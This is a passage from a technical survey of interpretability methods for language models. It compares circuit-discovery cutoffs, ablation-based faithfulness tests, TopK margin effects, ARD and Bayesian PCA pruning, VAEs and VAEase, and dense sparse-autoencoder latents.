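|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removing the connection has more than a minimum effect | Minimum effect |
| EAP | The k connections with the highest scores | k |
| Edge Pruning | Mask above a threshold | Target sparsity and threshold |
| IBCircuit | At most k of the largest gates | β and k |
| Sparse feature circuits | Estimated effect above a threshold | Threshold |
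| Attribution graphs | Top nodes holding a set share of influence | Share |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Number of nodes that reaches a target loss | Target loss |

A target loss is the easiest of these choices to justify, because it sets how well the circuit has to perform. The other settings are hard to interpret until someone has tested the circuit.

### Checking a circuit by ablation

The main test is a circuit's faithfulness after ablating everything else, which means replacing those activations with something uninformative. Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness as

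(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the model's preference for "are" over "is". M is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1.

A researcher can sweep the cutoff and plot faithfulness against circuit size. When Marks and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement, about 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 explained most of it in Gemma-2-2B. When they used neurons instead of latents, explaining half the behaviour took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and about 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. They left the first third of each circuit out of this test because early layers respond to specific words and the test sentences used different ones.

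The two circuits examined by hand had 86 and 223 nodes, and each had a faithfulness of only 0.21. An explanation that a person can read may therefore cover only a small part of the behaviour.

The reverse test ablates the circuit and leaves everything else in place. If the behaviour survives, the circuit omits components that can produce it. Marks and colleagues found that ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the models' performance on the task. Gao and colleagues found that removing their tiny circuits severely harmed performance on the tasks.

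These results depend on what replaces the ablated activations. Gao and colleagues use each node's average over the training data. They argue that swapping in activations from a paired prompt can miss essential parts of a circuit. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a swap would not disturb the nodes that copy the name, and those nodes would look irrelevant. Replacing a node with randomly drawn real values is a stricter test than using its average, and their circuits did much worse on it.

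IBCircuit needs an ablation test because training leaves every head partly open, so it never runs the final circuit, in which each head is fully on or fully off. Bian and colleagues' method finds a circuit using Gaussian noise, without altered prompts, but they tested the circuit with activations from altered prompts.

### Decisions close to the cutoff

A TopK autoencoder has its own cutoff. It scores every latent, keeps the k highest, and sets the rest to zero. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, switched off one latent in such an autoencoder and checked which latents the next layer's autoencoder kept. Across five public pairs of autoencoders, that selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases.

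A standard attribution graph cannot predict these changes because it holds the selection fixed. These changes matter because a latent that just passes the cutoff jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff value. When the selection changed, latents entering or leaving it accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. In a pair of autoencoders that keep every positive score, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5%, since their activations rise gradually from zero.

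Li proposed a "margin graph", which predicts the new scores and then applies the TopK rule again. On one pair of autoencoders for Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121 (predicting no change would give an error of 1). But it predicted the model's preference between verb forms less accurately than the standard graph, because the latents that entered and left the top K implied a larger change than actually occurred in the model. Many of the jumps are therefore products of the autoencoder's cutoff, and a latent's appearance in a graph is weak evidence if its score was close to that cutoff.

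### Do circuits recur, and do they belong to one task?

A circuit can pass an ablation test because it contains parts that the network needs for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks and five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top-scoring 10% of components. They formed a task circuit from the components kept in at least half of the examples, and did the same for individual neurons. As a control, they also ablated random sets of the same size and type.

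The table shows results with the scoring method EAP-IG. The last row compares the loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit with the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit found in the task circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

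The larger components recur across examples but are not specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, the layers that process each position in the text separately. Neurons recur less across examples but are more specific to a task. Autoencoder latents behaved much like neurons in the one model on which Li and Subramani tested them.

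This affects how to read IBCircuit's results for attention heads. A head can have an open gate because the network needs it for almost any text. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (2025) also finds that many neurons inside supposedly important components are irrelevant to the task. Gates on smaller units would address this, but the resulting circuit might describe few individual examples.

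The consensus rule is another cutoff, and neuron circuits are very sensitive to it. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear in 75% of examples instead of 50%, the task circuit's coverage of each example's circuit fell below 2%. At 85%, it was almost zero. Component circuits shrank more gradually and still covered 38.5% on average when a component had to appear in every example.

When Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, whether a component appeared in a circuit depended more on the scoring method than on the task. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

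## Can variance-based pruning choose different features for each input?

Classical ARD cannot choose different features for each input, because it learns one prior variance per feature from the whole data set. VAEase, a type of autoencoder introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), can do so by computing a separate variance for every latent on every input. It needed fewer latents for language-model activations than the alternatives tested. The paper did not test whether those latents help to explain the model's behaviour.

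### Fixed and input-dependent sparsity

Suppose a network's tendency to refuse depends on three latents, which fire on requests about weapons, malware and forged documents respectively. A probe with ARD keeps all three because each helps predict refusal somewhere in the data. This is fixed sparsity, where the probe uses the same features for every input. But a researcher explaining why the network refused one malware request needs only the malware latent. Choosing latents separately for each prompt is input-dependent sparsity.

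A probe on autoencoder latents uses the same weights for every prompt, but the latents that contribute to its output vary by prompt. Each latent contributes its weight times its activation, and most activations are zero on any one prompt. If ARD keeps 40 latents and 3 of them fire on a prompt, those 3 account for the difference between the probe's output and its baseline.

ARD can delete a rare latent even if it matters a great deal on the few prompts where it fires. If an orthogonal latent has an activation of 1 on m prompts and 0 on the rest, its weight has a standard error of σ/√m, where σ is the noise standard deviation. With σ = 1, a latent that fires on 1,000 prompts passes ARD's built-in cutoff if its estimated weight is above 0.03. A latent that fires on 10 prompts needs an estimate above 0.32, however many other prompts the data contain.

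### Bayesian PCA removes directions for the whole data set

The route from ARD to VAEase begins with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a data set varies most. In its probabilistic form, each data point is

x = Wz + average + noise,

where z holds a few latent factors with standard Gaussian priors, and each column of W is one direction. The user normally has to decide how many columns W should have. Bishop, in *Bayesian PCA*, uses ARD to decide instead. The model starts with one column fewer than the data have dimensions, and each column has its own prior variance. In a test with 300 points in 10 dimensions, the data had a standard deviation of 1.0 in three directions and 0.5 in the other seven. The model kept three columns.

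The algorithm alternates between fitting W and setting each column's prior variance to its squared length divided by d, the number of dimensions. Solving for the point where these updates settle gives the cutoff. With N data points and a noise variance of σ², a column can stay above zero only if the data's variance along it is at least

(√(d/N) + √(1 + d/N))² σ².

In the test, this cutoff is 1.44 times the noise variance. The three wide directions had about 4 times the noise variance, and chance variation would rarely bring any of the seven narrow ones up to the cutoff. So this version of ARD removes nearly all noise directions, whereas ARD in linear regression keeps almost a third of irrelevant features. It is stricter because Bishop's simplified update assumes that the data determine every entry of every column well, which shrinks weak columns more. With more data, the cutoff falls towards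 the noise variance, so ARD keeps weaker directions.

When ARD removes a column, it does so for every data point. A mixture of several such models avoids this, because each model covers one cluster of the data and keeps its own columns. Bishop fitted a mixture with six clusters to small images of the digits 2, 3 and 4. Each cluster kept between 54 and 63 of the 63 possible columns, so the selection could differ between clusters, but ARD removed very little.

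### How variational autoencoders switch off latents

A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the matrix W with a neural network called the decoder. A second network, the encoder, gives each latent a mean and a standard deviation δ for the current input. The decoder receives a value drawn from the Gaussian with that mean and δ. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which pulls every latent towards a mean of 0 and a δ of 1. A latent at these values carries no information about the input, so the decoder receives only noise from it. *Stick-Breaking Variational Autoencoders* (2016) describes how training then sets the weights leaving that latent to zero, which keeps the noise out of the reconstruction. In an example from *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), a VAE for handwritten digits used only 8 of its 16 latents, and setting the other 8 to zero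 made no visible difference.

When the decoder is linear, the connection with ARD is exact. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder*, prove that the surplus columns of such a decoder become exactly zero. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, analyse the same case. For a fixed decoder noise variance σ², the best squared length of a column is

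the larger of 0 and λ − σ²,

where λ is the data's variance along that column. ARD's rule for an orthogonal feature, the larger of 0 and z² − s², has the same form. A VAE fixes every latent's prior variance at 1, but the column's squared length does the same job, because it sets how much variance the latent adds to the data.

Lucas and colleagues also prove that the variational approximation adds no local optima in the linear case, so this pruning comes from the evidence itself. In deep networks, much of the extra pruning came from the approximation instead.

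*ARD-VAE* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2025) puts a true ARD prior on the latents, with a variance estimated from the encoded data. The variances of unused latents became small but not zero. To separate these latents from the rest, the method multiplied each variance by a measure of how strongly the decoder's output responds to that latent, then kept the latents that made up 99% of the total. On two synthetic image sets with six known factors, it kept an average of 5.8 and 6.4 of the 10 initial latents.

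On real images, the number of latents kept depended on the network as well as the data. For handwritten digits, three architectures that started with 16 latents kept 12.8, 8.0 and 14.6 of them. Each count applies to the whole data set rather than to individual inputs.

### Why the same latents stay on for every input

Consider a latent that the current input does not need, in a VAE with a linear decoder. Its mean is 0, and w is its column in the decoder. The latent adds

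δ²‖w‖²/2σ² + ½(δ² − 1 − log δ²)

to the loss. The first term is the damage its noise does to the reconstruction, and the second is the penalty for departing from the default.

Suppose the column has length 1 and the decoder noise variance σ² is 0.01. Leaving the latent at its default, with δ = 1, adds 50 to the loss, while making it precise, with δ close to 0.1, adds only 2.3. Training therefore keeps the latent precise even on inputs where it isn't needed. Setting the column to zero is the only way to avoid both penalties, but all inputs share the column, so this removes the latent for every input. As σ² shrinks, the penalty for leaving the latent at its default grows like 1/σ², while the penalty for making it precise grows only like log(1/σ²).

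A nonlinear decoder could in principle avoid the problem by using a few permanently active latents to signal which of the others to ignore. Lu and colleagues argue that this is hard to learn and that a decoder flexible enough to do it could also overfit. They prove that for some data sets even the best possible VAE has the wrong number of active latents. In their example, the data lie on a line, with extra data concentrated at one point, and the VAE has a single latent. That latent should be active for the line and inactive for the point, but the VAE cannot do both.

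### How VAEase closes a latent for one input

VAEase changes what the decoder receives. In place of the sampled value z, each latent passes on

(1 − δ)z.

If the latent is at its default, δ is 1 and the decoder gets exactly zero, but if the latent is precise, δ is close to 0 and its value passes through almost unchanged. The encoder computes δ separately for each input, so a latent can be zeroed on one input and passed through on the next without any change to the decoder's weights. The table repeats the calculation above for both models.

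| Encoder's standard deviation δ | Cost in a VAE | Cost in VAEase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 12.8 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 |

Closing an unneeded latent now adds no penalty. Intermediate values are penalized more than either extreme, which pushes each latent towards being fully open or fully closed.

Lu and colleagues prove a theorem about data that lie on several manifolds, which are smooth surfaces of possibly different dimensions. At the best solution, the reconstruction error goes to zero, and the number of active latents on almost every input equals the dimension of that input's manifold. The theorem has four main conditions:

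- The data lie exactly on the manifolds, each of which can be smoothly flattened.
- There are at least as many latents as the dimensions of all the manifolds added together.
- The encoder's and decoder's mean functions have a bounded rate of change.
- The decoder's noise variance approaches zero, and training finds the global minimum.

Real activations probably do not lie exactly on such surfaces, and nothing guarantees that training finds the global minimum. A second theorem shows that VAEase has a single minimum while a sparse autoencoder can have 2ᵈ, but it covers only one data point and a decoder whose directions are already known. The main theorem determines how many latents are active, but not which ones or whether a person could interpret them.

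### Fewer active latents on synthetic data and Pythia

The first test used 500,000 points from three 4-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. The second used four curved manifolds with dimensions 5, 5, 10 and 10. All the models reconstructed the data almost perfectly, so the table compares only the number of active latents on each subspace or manifold.

| Method | Three subspaces | Four curved manifolds |
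|---|---|---|
| True dimensions | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
| VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| Sparse autoencoder, L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top-k | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |

The three subspaces have 12 dimensions in total, so the VAE's count of 13 is what we would expect from one shared set of latents. On the curved manifolds, its counts vary and stay well below the total of 30, which suggests that the nonlinear decoder adapted a little.

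On the subspaces, the top-k autoencoder could use only 4 latents per input. Its latent count reached 10 because Lu and colleagues averaged each latent's activity over a whole subspace before counting, and different points in the same subspace used different latents. The count therefore depends on how consistently points in a subspace use the same latents, as well as on how few latents each point uses.

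The language model experiment used 2.1 million 512-dimensional activations from a Pythia model. The correct answer was unknown, so the goal was a low reconstruction error with few active latents per input.

| Method | Average active latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 87.9 | 48.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, log penalty | 58.2 | 45.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder, L1 penalty | 38.2 | 46.2 |
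| Sparse autoencoder, top-k | 30.0 | 45.1 |
| VAEase | 22.5 | 39.5 |

VAEase had the fewest active latents and the lowest error. It also did best on embeddings of Yelp reviews, with 16.7 active latents and an error of 0.187, compared with 30.0 active latents and an error of 0.217 for top-k.

These autoencoders were unusually small, with 300 latents for 512-dimensional activations. Researchers normally use autoencoders with many more latents than activation dimensions for explanations. If language involves thousands of separate concepts, 300 latents would also violate the theorem's second condition. Lu and colleagues put explanations of language models outside the scope of their work and compared only counts and errors, so the lower count is not yet evidence of a better explanation.

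### How they counted the active latents

VAEase still needs a cutoff. In theory, every δ² approaches either 0 or 1, but in a trained network the values only come close. Lu and colleagues sorted the latents into a low group and a high group, placing the boundary where the values within each group varied least. This rule has no setting to tune, but it always produces two groups. If the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would still split them at 0.5 and give a count of active latents.

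They checked the counts on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, by masking latents one after another. The error stayed flat until they began to mask informative latents, and VAEase needed the fewest latents to keep it flat. This supports the cutoff for that data set.

On handwritten digits, VAEase used almost the same latents for every image. About 16 were active per image, and the active sets for two images differed on average by only 0.3 latents within a class and 0.5 between classes. The sets varied more on FashionMNIST, by 0.7 latents within a class and 2.1 between classes, out of about 12. The digits result shows that a model able to adapt its selection to each input may hardly do so, though digits may simply need much the same latents.

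### Autoencoders with the cutoff built in

Sparse autoencoders for language models commonly use an explicit cutoff to select latents for each input. A top-k autoencoder keeps the k most active latents for every input. A JumpReLU autoencoder instead learns a separate threshold for each latent, passes activations above it unchanged and sets those below it to zero, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs.

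Both are selection thresholds. Unlike a threshold applied to ARD weights after the fit, they operate throughout training, so the encoder and decoder can adjust to them. The user still controls sparsity by choosing k or, for JumpReLU, either a penalty strength or a target number of active latents.

A constant k is a poor match for text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the estimated dimension of language-model activations rose steadily as the context grew. They also proved that if k is no larger than the local dimension of the data, an accurate autoencoder must sometimes use different latents for nearly identical inputs. For example, an autoencoder that can use only one latent at a time has to divide a circle into arcs, each with its own latent. The selected latents can therefore change because k is small, even when the content has hardly changed. This adds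 to the problem of latents close to the cutoff, which made the top-k attribution graphs in the previous section unreliable.

Combining learned variances with these cutoffs has not worked well so far. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) added a VAE's sampling noise to the latents before the top-k selection, with 2,048 latents and k = 256. The share of variance explained fell from 90% to 33%, and removing the Kullback–Leibler penalty recovered only 3.9% of the loss. The noise itself caused the drop, because it had a standard deviation of at least 0.05, while the last latent selected and the first one rejected in an ordinary top-k autoencoder typically differed by 0.0001.

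In one trained model, two passes over the same token selected sets of latents with an average overlap of 0.11, measured as for the circuits in the previous section. Random selection would give 0.07. JumpReLU selected more stable sets but did not reliably control their size. At the two highest noise levels, it produced 122 and 203 active latents against a target of 256.

These results come from one layer of a small language model. They do not contradict the VAEase results, because VAEase reduces the noise before it reaches the decoder and has no hard selection step. But they do show that it matters where the noise is added. Baker and Li suggest adding it to the decision to open or close a latent, as hard-concrete masks do, and keeping the latent's size separate.

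### Latents that fire on much of the text

With input-dependent selection, each latent should ideally fire on only a few inputs, but some fire on a large share of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) calls a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. A researcher who considered dense latents to be training errors could delete them to shorten explanations.

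Sun and colleagues tested whether autoencoder training creates dense latents. They removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the model's activations. Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative in these autoencoders, so they need two latents to represent one line, and at least one of the pair is often active.

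Some dense latents have a recognisable role. One group tracks how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, information that could be useful at every position. Another affects how certain the model is about the next word. Removing the direction of one latent in this group changed the uncertainty of the model's predictions much more than removing random latents did.

Other dense latents seem to change meaning with the context. In one text, a pair of them separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such directions and used another language model to judge whether the new text matched the latent's earlier examples. For the pairs where steering worked best, the judgment was inconclusive in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the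 same context, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other contexts. A label based on other texts may therefore be wrong for a given input, even if a method selects the right latent for it.
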